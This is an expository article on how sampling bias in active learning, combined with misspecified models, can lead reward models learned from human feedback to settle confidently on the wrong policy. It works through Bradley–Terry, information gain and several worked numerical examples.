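# Sampling bias in active learning and its effect on reward models built to find the best policy

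## Learning a reward from questions the learner chooses

Active learning is machine learning in which the learner chooses which cases to have labelled, usually based on earlier answers. It suits problems with many cases but few labels. A hospital may hold a million scans but have the money for radiologists to read only two thousand, so the choice of scans matters. Choosing cases this way introduces sampling bias, a mismatch between the cases the learner asked about and the cases later used to judge its model.

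Researchers also use active learning to find out what people want. A system asks a person questions, fits a reward function to the answers, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under that function.

### The active-learning loop

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, divide each round of active learning into three steps. First, the algorithm scores every candidate question with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful the answer would be, and picks the highest-scoring one. Someone then answers the question. Finally, the algorithm adds the answer to its data and refits the model. The scores depend on the model, so they change with every refit, and the next round may favour a quite different question. According to the *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025), the process starts with a small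 labelled set and a large unlabelled pool, and continues until it meets a stopping rule, commonly that the budget has run out.

Labelling a random sample needs no loop, because the choice of cases doesn't depend on the labels and one can choose them all before labelling starts. The sample also resembles the pool, apart from chance variation. If a tenth of the photographs in a pool show night scenes, about a tenth of a random sample will too, whereas an active learner whose model does badly on night scenes may use half its labels on them.

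That concentration is why the learner needs fewer answers. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several ways of choosing which pairs of items a person should compare. Their best method uses the format of a Swiss chess tournament and pairs items by an estimate of how much the learner would learn from the answer. When only a small number of comparisons was allowed, it clearly outperformed the usual random pairing.

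### Policies, reward models and the price of an answer

A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the current room temperature, and the available actions are heater on and heater off. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. "Heater on below 70, off above" is one policy, and whether it is the best depends on how quickly the room warms and cools. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

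Nobody can write a reward for considerate driving or a helpful reply in one line, as an engineer can for the thermostat. A reward model is a learned function that scores outcomes or behaviour and stands in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training chat assistants, people judge pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and an optimiser then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well.

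The judgements are the expensive part. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way, so even one comparison per prompt would cost $33,000 at a dollar per label. A data contract of half a million dollars is considered small. Developers still pay for human labels because machine labels have their own defects. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias.

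Robotics has the same imbalance on a smaller scale. A simulated robot can practise millions of movements overnight, but a person who watches clips and answers questions tires within the hour. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) assume that expert answers are much harder to obtain than practice, so the learner should find a good policy with as few questions as possible.

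### Ratings and comparisons

Most questions take one of two forms. In a rating query, the person sees a single item and gives it a number, such as a score from 1 to 5 for a written reply. In robotics, the item may be one state of the world or a trajectory, which is a record of what a robot did over a period of time. Lindner and colleagues treat a numerical answer as the true reward plus random noise, which makes learning from ratings an ordinary curve-fitting problem.

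A comparison query shows two items and asks which is better. Some interfaces offer degrees of preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Early work on chat assistants used an eight-point scale of this kind, but the developers reduced each answer to a choice between A and B before training the reward model.

Comparisons are much more common than ratings in practice, though ratings are often kept as side information. With comparisons, people don't have to keep a steady scale in mind across hundreds of items, and it doesn't matter that one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. But a comparison carries no information about absolute quality. Someone who prefers reply A to reply B may think both are wrong.

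### From choices to rewards

To learn from comparisons, the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* at *a*'s share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of an item is the exponential of its reward *r*, the rule becomes

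P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose *a* has a reward of 5 and *b* a reward of 3. The difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88, so the person should choose *a* 88 per cent of the time. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99 per cent. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 105 and 103 would also give 88 per cent, and no number of comparisons could distinguish them from 5 and 3.

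Training uses the same formula to estimate rewards from recorded choices. For each choice, the algorithm computes the probability that the current reward model assigns to it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. With a reward difference of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose the higher-scoring item and 2.13 if the person chose the other. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as it can.

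All of this rests on an assumption about people, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out. Every reply must have a fixed true value. Each annotator may add a personal bias to that value, but the difference between the biases on any two replies must follow the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real labels also depend on fatigue, the wording of the instructions and disagreement about values, and recommends reading the model as a local approximation to a more complicated process. Lambert likewise calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

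One common extension lets annotators differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes versions that multiply the reward difference by a factor β, which is higher for annotators whose choices follow the rewards more closely. With a reward difference of 2, an annotator with a β of 0.5 picks the better item 73 per cent of the time, and one with a β of 2 picks it 98 per cent of the time.

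### What an answer is worth

An active learner has to estimate how useful a question will be before it receives the answer. Many methods do this with Bayesian statistics, where the learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis. These probabilities are called the prior before an answer and the posterior once they have been revised to account for it.

Suppose a thermostat must learn whether a household values warmth or a low heating bill, and its prior gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. It asks the household to choose between a warm, expensive evening and a cool, cheap one. The warm evening is better by 2 units of reward if the household values warmth, and worse by 2 if it values a low bill. The household picks the warm evening. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that answer has a probability of 88 per cent if the household values warmth and 12 per cent if it values a low bill,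 so the posterior probability that it values warmth is 88 per cent.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines information gain as the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. Entropy measures uncertainty, and ranges from zero bits for certainty to one bit for an even split between two hypotheses. In the thermostat example, it falls from 1 bit to 0.53, a gain of 0.47. The opposite answer would have produced the same gain, so 0.47 bits is also the expected information gain, the average over the possible answers. If the thermostat had asked about two evenings with the same temperature and the same bill, both hypotheses would have given each answer a 50% chance, and the expected gain would have been zero. Repeating the first question is still informative, since people sometimes answer out of character, but the expected gain drops to about 0.21 bits.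 An acquisition function based on information gain therefore tends to choose a different question once it has a fairly clear answer.

Such a rule also avoids some uninformative questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) contrasts it with volume removal, an older rule that picks the comparison expected to eliminate the largest part of the space of possible rewards. Volume removal can select pairs that look equally good to the person, who then has little basis for choosing. In a user study reported in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered fifteen questions from each method and rated how easy it was to choose. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every environment.

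Information gain has to be measured about something specific, because a learner can learn a lot about one thing and nothing about another. A widely used rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) measures the information gained about the model's parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that this can differ greatly from the information the user needs. In one example, the user wants to predict a curve between 0 and 1, but the learner takes measurements further and further away. The information each measurement gives about the parameters grows without limit, while the information it gives about the curve between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. In one of their experiments, models trained on the questions BALD selected became less accurate as the pool of candidate questions grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure cases to select. They propose measuring the information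 gained about predictions on the cases that matter. A learner whose purpose is to act can use a still narrower measure, the information gained about the difference in reward between the policies that might be best, as Information Directed Reward Learning does.

Whatever the learner wants to learn about, it uses its own model to compute the expected gain from a question. The model supplies the possible answers, their probabilities and the update that would follow each answer.

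### Two places where the model can be wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. More answers can help a learner find the true hypothesis only if its model includes that hypothesis, and a misspecified model contains only wrong ones. When a system learns rewards from people, the misspecification can be in the set of reward functions it considers or in its model of how people respond.

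The reward class is the set of reward functions that the learner can represent. Liu and colleagues use the linear class as their example, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the learner adjusts the weights. Suppose a household likes 70°F best and dislikes both 60 and 80. If the thermostat's only feature is the temperature, every reward function in its class is a straight line. Warmer is always better, cooler is always better, or temperature makes no difference, and no weight can make the reward peak at 70. Linear classes are common in this field, and three of the five earlier active methods that Lindner and colleagues compare with their own work only with linear classes. A large neural network can represent far more functions, but it still gives each item a single number, and Lambert doubts that one number can capture everything that goes into a human preference.

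The human response model is the assumed rule that links a person's reward function to their answers, including their errors. Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of a broader rule called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of how the wrong response model can mislead a learner even when the reward class is adequate. A person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a modest reward nearby and misses a larger one further off. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the far reward cannot be much better than the near one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards much more than the irrationality itself did.

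Some mistakes about people are harmless. If everybody's β is 0.5 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner will estimate every reward difference at half its true size, which doesn't change the ranking of items or policies. If people are reliable on some kinds of question and careless on others, the estimates shrink unevenly and the ranking can change. How much error to expect in general is less settled. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of learning rewards from observed behaviour, argue that the true link between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce a large error in the reward, but that under some further assumptions the reward error is at most proportional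 to the model error. In its experiments, better human models consistently gave better rewards.

Misspecification is a problem throughout statistics, but Rainforth and colleagues argue that it is especially dangerous when the same model is used both to interpret the data and to choose which data to collect. In their extreme example, a learner assumes that a relationship is linear, so the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, whatever its prior. A thermostat that assumed a linear reward and chose its questions this way would ask for ratings of only the coldest and hottest rooms. It would never ask about 70°F, where the answer would reveal the mistake. A learner trying only to find the best policy has a further reason to leave questions unasked, since it can ignore anything that doesn't bear on the policies it still thinks might be best. What happens when a learner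 uses a wrong model to choose its questions, with the aim of finding the policy that the same model rates highest?

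## How choosing the questions biases what is learned

A learning algorithm compares models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model does on a single case. In classification, the loss may be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a reward model trained on comparisons, it is the penalty computed from the Bradley–Terry formula. An active learner can average the loss only over the cases it chose to ask about, so the model that does best on those may not do best on the cases the user cares about.

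### The average loss over chosen cases

The cases the user cares about form the target distribution. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, call the average loss over this distribution the population risk and write it as

r = E[L(y, f(x))]

Here x is a case, y is its label, f is the model, L is the loss, and E stands for the average over the target distribution. For a reward model, x would be a pair of replies and y the person's choice between them. Computing r exactly would take a label for every possible case, so learners use the plain average over the M cases whose labels they have:

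R = (1/M) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_M, f(x_M))]

For a model fixed in advance, if the M cases are a random sample, the expected loss on each of them is r, so the expected value of R is also r. An active learner uses the first nine answers to choose its tenth case, often because that case is difficult for the current model, and the expected loss on a case chosen this way generally differs from r. The expected value of R is the average of those M expected losses, so R is a biased estimate of r. Extra labels make R less noisy, but it still settles on the wrong value unless the learner labels almost the whole pool. According to Farquhar and colleagues, almost all research on active learning uses R anyway.

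In the earlier example, night scenes are a tenth of the photographs in the pool but get half the labels. Suppose model A mislabels 40 per cent of night scenes and 5 per cent of day scenes, so its true error is 8.5 per cent. Model B mislabels 20 per cent of night scenes and 10 per cent of day scenes, so its true error is 11 per cent. On the learner's own data, A's error is about 22.5 per cent and B's is about 15 per cent, so a learner choosing between them will pick B. The term "sampling bias" covers both this wrong choice and the mismatch between the labelled data and the pool that causes it.

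Farquhar and colleagues call this a statistical bias, to distinguish it from overfitting bias, which comes from testing a model on the answers it was trained on. The model has adapted to the quirks of those answers, so its loss on them is misleadingly low. This also happens with random samples, and the usual remedy is to test the model on labelled cases held back from training. Statistical bias affects even a model written down before seeing any data, like A and B above. Holding back some of the actively chosen answers wouldn't remove it, because they are as unrepresentative as the rest. A randomly drawn test set would give an unbiased estimate of r, but the learner would still have trained on the wrong average. Reweighting the answers can remove the statistical bias, but it does nothing about overfitting.

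### A group the learner never asks about

In the photograph example, the learner's data made both models look worse than they were, but the bias can also make a model look perfect. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the learner has to find a threshold on a line, labelling every point to the left of it minus and every point to the right plus. The learner uses uncertainty sampling, asking about the case on which the current model is least confident. Here that is always the unlabelled point nearest the current threshold.

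The points lie in four groups, and no threshold gets all of them right:

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True labels | Threshold in the middle of the centre group | Threshold just right of the far-left group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | minus | correct | correct |
| Near left | 5% | plus | all wrong | correct |
| Centre | 5% | left half minus, right half plus | correct | left half wrong |
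| Far right | 45% | plus | correct | correct |
| **Total error** | | | **5%** | **2.5%** |

The learner starts with a few random labels. Since 90 per cent of the data lies in the two outer groups, these labels may well all come from those groups, and a threshold placed midway between the two groups falls in the centre group. The learner next queries the unlabelled point nearest the threshold, which is in the centre group, as is every point it queries later. The answers move the threshold to the middle of the centre group, where the labels change from minus to plus, and it stays there. Its error is 5 per cent however many labels the learner requests, although a different threshold has an error of 2.5 per cent.

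The learner never queries the near-left group, yet it classifies the whole group as minus with high confidence, because this kind of model measures confidence by distance from the threshold and the group lies far from it. The labels from the centre group also seem to support this classification, since under any single threshold, if a point in the centre is minus, everything to its left must be minus too. That inference follows from the model's assumption that a single threshold separates the labels, but the assumption is false for these data.

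The plain average R does not reveal this problem. On the queried points, the learner's threshold makes almost no mistakes, while the better threshold gets about half of the centre group wrong. A random sample of 1,000 points would contain about 50 from the near-left group and 25 minus points from the centre. On that sample, the learner's threshold would make about 50 mistakes and the better threshold about 25, so the learner would choose the better one.

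A starting sample of ten random labels misses the near-left group altogether about 60 per cent of the time, while a sample of a hundred misses it less than 1 per cent of the time. But Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are many more places such a group could be.

A less rigid rule would ask about every case with some probability and about uncertain cases more often. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, work out what a learner using such a rule minimises. Each answer changes the model by an amount that depends on the gradient of the loss. If the learner asks about a case with probability U, the average change from that case is U times what it would be if the learner always asked about it. Where these scaled gradients are the gradient of some other loss, the learner is in effect minimising that loss, which Liu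 and Li call the equivalent loss.

Suppose a standard logistic model gives the true label of one case a probability of only 1 per cent. If the learner queried every case, the gradient on the model's score from this confident mistake would have a size of 0.99, about twice the 0.5 from a case at 50 per cent. Now suppose the learner queries each case with a probability equal to that of its less likely label, a common measure of uncertainty. The average gradient falls to 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the confident mistake, but only to 0.25 for the uncertain case. The confident mistake now counts for about a twenty-fifth as much as the uncertain case. The learner will eventually query it, but the model's confidence makes the correction very slow.

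### Keeping every plausible classifier

A learner can avoid sampling bias by keeping track of all the classifiers that might still be the best. CAL, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, keeps every classifier that agrees with all the answers so far. Cases arrive one at a time, and CAL requests a label only when the remaining classifiers disagree about the case. Otherwise, it infers the label they agree on.

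CAL assumes that some classifier in the class makes no mistakes. That assumption fails on the four-group data, and CAL can fail there in the same way. A single minus answer from the centre group rules out every threshold further left, including the better one, and all the remaining thresholds label the near-left group minus. If an answer from the near-left group comes first, CAL finds the better threshold. Near-left points are twice as common as minus points in the centre, so CAL would succeed about two times in three.

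DHM, also named after its authors, drops the assumption. It keeps every classifier whose error so far is within a margin of the lowest, with the margin wide enough that the best classifier is almost certainly kept. On Dasgupta's data, DHM keeps both thresholds in the table until there is enough evidence to tell an error of 5 per cent from one of 2.5 per cent. The two thresholds classify the near-left group differently, so DHM requests labels from that group.

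DHM also adds every case it receives to its training data, with either the real label or an inferred one, so the mix of cases matches the target distribution. Some inferred labels may be wrong. But DHM infers a label only when all the remaining classifiers agree on it, so a wrong label changes all their error counts equally and does not affect their ranking.

The nearest-point learner failed because it measured confidence using only its single best guess at the threshold. Points far from that threshold always count as certain, even when another threshold that fits nearly as well would give them the opposite label. Asking about points near a boundary can't have caused the failure, because DHM also ends up asking mostly about points near the best classifier's boundary.

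The protection costs labels. When some threshold is perfect, a binary search can find it to within one part in a million with about 20 labels, where random sampling needs about a million. When no classifier is perfect, Dasgupta gives these approximate requirements, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors:

random sampling: d/ε + dν/ε²

DHM: θ × (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

In these formulas, ε is the error the user will accept beyond that of the best classifier, ν is the best classifier's own error, and d is the richness of the class. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much of the data the remaining classifiers disagree about as they get closer to the best one. It is 2 for thresholds, but can be arbitrarily large for some other classes. If ν is zero, only the logarithmic term remains and the saving is very large. If ν is large compared with ε, the last terms dominate, and DHM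 needs about θν times as many labels as random sampling. For thresholds with a best error of 2.5 per cent, it needs about a twentieth as many. The saving shrinks as the class fits the data less well. No active learner can avoid this entirely, since for any class there are data on which every method needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels.

In practice DHM does less well than the formulas suggest. The known ways of setting the margin are usually far too cautious, so it keeps poor classifiers for too long and requests too many labels. To see how well it could do, Dasgupta ran it on a ten-dimensional problem with a margin set from the best classifier's actual error, which a real learner wouldn't know. DHM requested fewer than 70 labels in a stream of 500 points, and after 50 it was as accurate as random sampling would be after about 500. But it had no advantage until the error had fallen to about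 8 per cent, which was only about three percentage points above the best possible error of 5 per cent.

### Inconsistency in experiments

A learning method is consistent if, with unlimited labels, it arrives at the best model in its class. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency*, Li (2020) tested whether uncertainty sampling is consistent. This is hard to test with an ordinary pool because once the learner has labelled everything in it, active and random sampling have the same data and produce the same model.

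Li therefore compared three versions of uncertainty sampling. In the usual version, the learner can ask about each point only once. In the second, points stay in the pool and can be asked about repeatedly. The third has no pool, and Li generated each new point exactly on the current boundary and drew its label from the true probabilities. The classifier, a logistic regression, started with two labelled points per class and asked one question per round. Li tested it on 20,000 fresh points and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

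One of the two artificial datasets had two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The average distance of the labelled points from the ideal boundary shows how unrepresentative each sample was. It was 1.01 for random sampling, 0.23 for the usual version, 0.13 when points stayed in the pool, and 0.11 when every query lay on the boundary. Querying on the boundary always gave the learner the point with the least certain prediction, but this version ended with a higher error than random sampling. When points stayed in the pool, the learner eventually queried only the two points on either side of the boundary, alternating between them.

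The other dataset had one class in the middle and the other class split into two clusters, one on each side. The learner queried only the middle cluster and one outer cluster until it had used up all their points. Ignoring the third cluster did not raise the error rate, which was about 25 per cent, the best a single boundary can do if the two classes are equally common. But the logistic loss got worse as the pool grew, probably because the model made confident wrong predictions about the ignored cluster.

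Sampling bias and regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages overconfident models, both contributed to the trouble in Li's experiments. In the two versions without the usual pool, the logistic loss rose as labels accumulated. Li traced this to the penalty, which stayed the same size while the total loss grew with every label, and so lost influence. That is usually harmless with random data, but here the model was fitting near-duplicates with increasing confidence. When Li divided the total loss by the number of labels, the rise disappeared. The experiments show that common schemes can be inconsistent, but they use one-dimensional artificial data and don't show how often this inconsistency occurs elsewhere.

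In *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for an even simpler learner. It estimates the mean of each class, puts the boundary halfway between the two means, and asks about a point exactly on the boundary. Suppose it has three examples of each class, with means of −1 and 1. It asks about 0. If the answer is the lower class, that class's mean moves up to −0.75 and the boundary moves to 0.125. Whatever the answer, one of the means moves inward, so the two can only approach each other. Penzel and colleagues show that the means always converge on some boundary, but if either mean ever passes the true boundary, the learner's boundary can't get back to the true one.

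In 1,000 simulated runs of 500 queries each, the learner became less and less likely to be able to reach the true boundary as it made more queries, and it lost that ability sooner when the classes overlapped more. Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling when the classes were separate, but when they overlapped it was slightly ahead only for the first few queries and then stayed behind. The learner went wrong because it treated the points it had asked about as typical members of their class, although it had picked them for being borderline. A poor choice of model class wasn't the cause, since the simulated classes were exactly the bell curves that the learner assumed.

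Active learning for monitoring engineering structures has also relied on classifiers that model how the data in each class are distributed. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) warns that choosing queries for their relevance to a decision, such as when to inspect a structure, is more susceptible to sampling bias than traditional active learning.

### When the bias helps

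Uncertainty sampling has also produced results that look too good. In the 1994 paper that introduced it, Lewis and Gale trained text classifiers on 999 chosen examples and compared them with classifiers trained on all 319,463. The classifiers trained on the small sample had the better average score for six of the ten categories.

In *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, Mussmann and Liang explain how uncertainty sampling can reduce a classifier's zero-one loss. This is the share of cases the classifier gets wrong, and it is usually what the user cares about. Minimising it directly is computationally hard, so learners minimise a smoother substitute such as the logistic loss. When the model is misspecified, the two losses can have different minima. Points far from the decision boundary still contribute to the logistic loss and can pull the boundary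 the wrong way. A small shift of the boundary changes the number of mistakes only at the points it crosses, which are the points uncertainty sampling selects. They prove that, with enough candidates to choose from, sufficient regularisation and some smoothness conditions, the average update moves the model in a direction that reduces the zero-one loss.

A learner that moves towards lower error can still get stuck in a local minimum, as Dasgupta's does. To get from the centre group to the better threshold, it would have to cross the gap between the centre and near-left groups, where the error rises to 7.5 per cent. Mussmann and Liang built a two-dimensional example with clusters holding 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the data, in which a straight boundary can settle in any of four positions, each misclassifying one cluster. Starting from one labelled point per class, uncertainty sampling ended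 with an error of just over 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the starting points. Minimising the logistic loss over the whole distribution gives an error of 18 per cent, so only the lowest of the four outcomes is an improvement.

Mussmann and Liang then ran uncertainty sampling on 25 real datasets, ten times for each of 13 random starting sample sizes from 2 to 7,000 points. Some runs ended with a lower error than training on the full dataset, but for most datasets and most starting sizes, the average error was higher than with random sampling. Larger starting samples reduced both the average error and the variation between runs, so they recommend these over the common practice of starting with one point per class.

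Other results show that uncertainty sampling is safe, or even better than random sampling, under some conditions. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one such scheme reaches the best predictor for linear models. Liu and Li note that convergence results for queries based on distance from the boundary have assumed that a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, which rules out cases like Dasgupta's. They prove that if the equivalent loss is convex, with no separate valleys, the guaranteed limit on classification error can be at least as good as for random sampling with the same expected number of labels. *Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (2024) describes a setting in which neural networks trained with either method fit their training data, but test error gets close to zero only with uncertainty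 sampling and stays above a fixed level with random sampling. Farquhar and colleagues find that the bias can help large neural networks trained on little data but harms linear regression.

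## Why a wrong model turns the bias into lasting error and false confidence

There is a strong Bayesian argument that choosing questions based on earlier answers does no harm if the learner's model of the answers is correct and the learner uses every answer it has received. Under those conditions, the rule that picked the questions cancels out of Bayes' theorem. Market researchers argued about this in the 2000s because one of their most popular surveys was adaptive.

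### The case for ignoring how the questions were chosen

The survey uses conjoint analysis, in which consumers say how strongly they prefer one product to another and the analyst estimates how much each feature adds to a product's value. This amount is called the feature's partworth. The adaptive version uses a consumer's earlier answers to pick pairs that should be almost equally attractive, since an obvious choice reveals little.

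Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argued that this distorts the estimates. They simulated 1,000 identical shoppers for a laptop bag with ten attributes. The attributes' true partworths ran from 10 to 100. Each shopper answered 20 adaptive questions with random, unbiased errors. The estimates were 18 per cent too high for the least important attribute and about 12 per cent too high for the most important. The most important attribute was worth $150 to a shopper but was estimated at $142, so a firm relying on that estimate would have left it out if adding it cost $145.

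Hauser and Toubia attribute the bias to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. From many candidate pairs, the survey software picks the one with the smallest estimated difference. That estimate is probably the smallest partly because of errors in earlier answers, so the true difference tends to be larger than expected. When Hauser and Toubia redrew the errors so that the choice of questions no longer depended on them, the bias disappeared.

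Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, accepted that the bias exists but replied that an analyst can ignore it once the data are in. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters, x₁ to xₙ for the questions, y₁ to yₙ for the answers, and Q for the probability that the rule picks a given question. Bayes' theorem makes the posterior probability of θ proportional to

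P(θ) × [P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, θ)] × [Q(x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | earlier questions and answers)]

The rule chooses each question using only the recorded questions and answers, so the probability of that choice, Q, is the same for every θ. Q therefore cancels when the learner rescales the probabilities of the different θ to add up to one. Suppose one learner draws ten questions at random and another picks the same ten for their usefulness. If they start with the same prior and get the same answers, they end with the same posterior.

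The bias is still real, as an average over surveys that might have taken place. Three researchers illustrate this in a conference paper published by Sawtooth Software (2008), the company that sells the adaptive survey. Two features have true values of 1 and 2, and each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The first two questions ask about one feature each. The third asks about the difference between the two features if the first two answers have the same sign, and about their sum otherwise, so that the expected answer is near zero. The least-squares estimates average 1.20 and 2.41 over a very large number of simulated respondents. The researchers argue that this average over imaginary data shouldn't affect an analyst who already has real data. Also, if the true parameters are a draw from a Bayesian learner's prior, the learner's 90 per cent intervals contain them 90 per cent of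 the time, whatever rule picks the questions.

*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to surveys in which people choose from menus. The argument then requires that the first menu not depend on the respondent's tastes, and that the analyst keep every answer that shaped a later menu. Suppose a survey opens by asking which features matter to the respondent and uses the answers to build the first menu, but the analyst then discards those answers. The first menu carries information about the respondent's tastes that the analyst's likelihood leaves out, so the estimates stay wrong however many people take the survey, although the error shrinks as each person answers more questions. Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation had discarded such opening answers.

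The argument also fails for the class-mean learner that Penzel and colleagues studied, because its likelihood did not account for the learner picking its own cases.

### What a wrong model changes

MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, proposed several ways of choosing data by their expected information. He warned that they all assume a correct set of hypotheses, and that this assumption might prove to be their main weakness. The argument for ignoring the selection rule makes the same assumption, because it holds only if there is some value of θ for which P(y | x, θ) is the true probability of each answer to each question.

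When no such value exists, Q still cancels, and two learners with the same data still reach the same posterior. But different rules produce different data, and under a wrong model, learners using different rules can reach different conclusions even with unlimited data.

To see where a learner ends up, take a single question x and compare the model's probabilities for the answers with the true ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(x, θ) is the average of log P_true(y | x) − log P(y | x, θ) over the true answers. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. If σ(x) is the share of questions that are about x, the expected divergence is

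K(θ, σ) = the sum over all x of σ(x) × D(x, θ)

The best-fitting wrong model is the θ that minimizes K. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), Berk showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the actual distribution of the observations. When K has a single minimum, that set contains only the minimizing θ.

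Each answer multiplies the odds of θ₁ against θ₂ by the ratio of that answer's probability under θ₁ to its probability under θ₂. The average logarithm of this ratio is K(θ₂, σ) − K(θ₁, σ). If θ₁ has the smaller divergence K, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the number of answers, even if both values are badly wrong.

Berk's result applies to observations from a fixed distribution. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners whose actions determine what they observe. In that paper, σ is the share of the learner's past choices that went to each action. The posterior concentrates on models whose divergence is close to the minimum for those shares, and that minimum changes as the shares change.

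If the model class is correctly specified, the true θ has zero divergence on every question, so it minimises K whatever the mix of questions. Otherwise, every θ is wrong about some questions, and the mix determines how much each error counts. Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* (2006), proves a corresponding result for maximum-likelihood estimates in a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Sampling from anything other than the target distribution can leave a bias that remains however many answers are collected, unless the model is correct or the answers are importance-weighted. Importance weights count each answer in inverse proportion to the chance that its question was sampled.

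### Two policies and one feature

A very small example is enough to show the effect, and later sections return to it. A delivery robot can follow policy A or policy B. The learner describes each policy by a single feature x, which is +1 for A and −1 for B. The true reward is 1 for A and 3 for B, so B is better. The learner's reward class is

r = θ × x

Under this model the two rewards are always equal and opposite, θ for A and −θ for B, so no θ can give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3. The model class lacks a constant term. If it had one, so that r = a + θx, then a = 2 and θ = −1 would fit both policies exactly.

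People rate one policy at a time, and a share p of the ratings is about B. If the learner assumes normally distributed noise of fixed size, minimising the expected divergence is the same as minimising the average squared error, which is

(1 − p)(1 − θ)² + p(3 + θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p. The model favours A when θ is positive, which means p is below 25 per cent.

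| Share of ratings about B | Fitted θ | Predicted reward of A (true value 1) | Predicted reward of B (true value 3) | Policy with the higher prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | −1 | A |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | A |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 50% | −1 | −1 | 1 | B |
| 100% | −3 | −3 | 3 | B |

These are the values for unlimited data, so more ratings in the same proportions wouldn't change them. A learner that asks about B a tenth of the time will still favour A after a million ratings, 100,000 of which are scores of about 3 for B, because each rating of B lowers θ but is offset by nine ratings of A that raise it.

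With the constant term, any mix of both policies leads to a = 2 and θ = −1, so an unbalanced mix only slows learning.

### Certainty about the wrong policy

A Bayesian learner produces a spread along with its estimate, and one might hope that a wrong model would at least give a wide one. Suppose the prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner assumes that each rating has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ratings in fact have no noise, so A always gets 1 and B always gets 3. Since x² is 1 for both policies, the posterior after n ratings is normal, with

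mean = (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ) / (n + 1)

standard deviation = 1 / √(n + 1)

Ten ratings of A give a mean of 10/11, or 0.91, and a standard deviation of 0.30. Zero is three standard deviations below the mean, so the learner gives A a 99.9 per cent probability of being better. Five ratings of each policy give a mean of (5 − 15)/11, or −0.91, with the same standard deviation, so the learner gives B a 99.9 per cent probability of being better.

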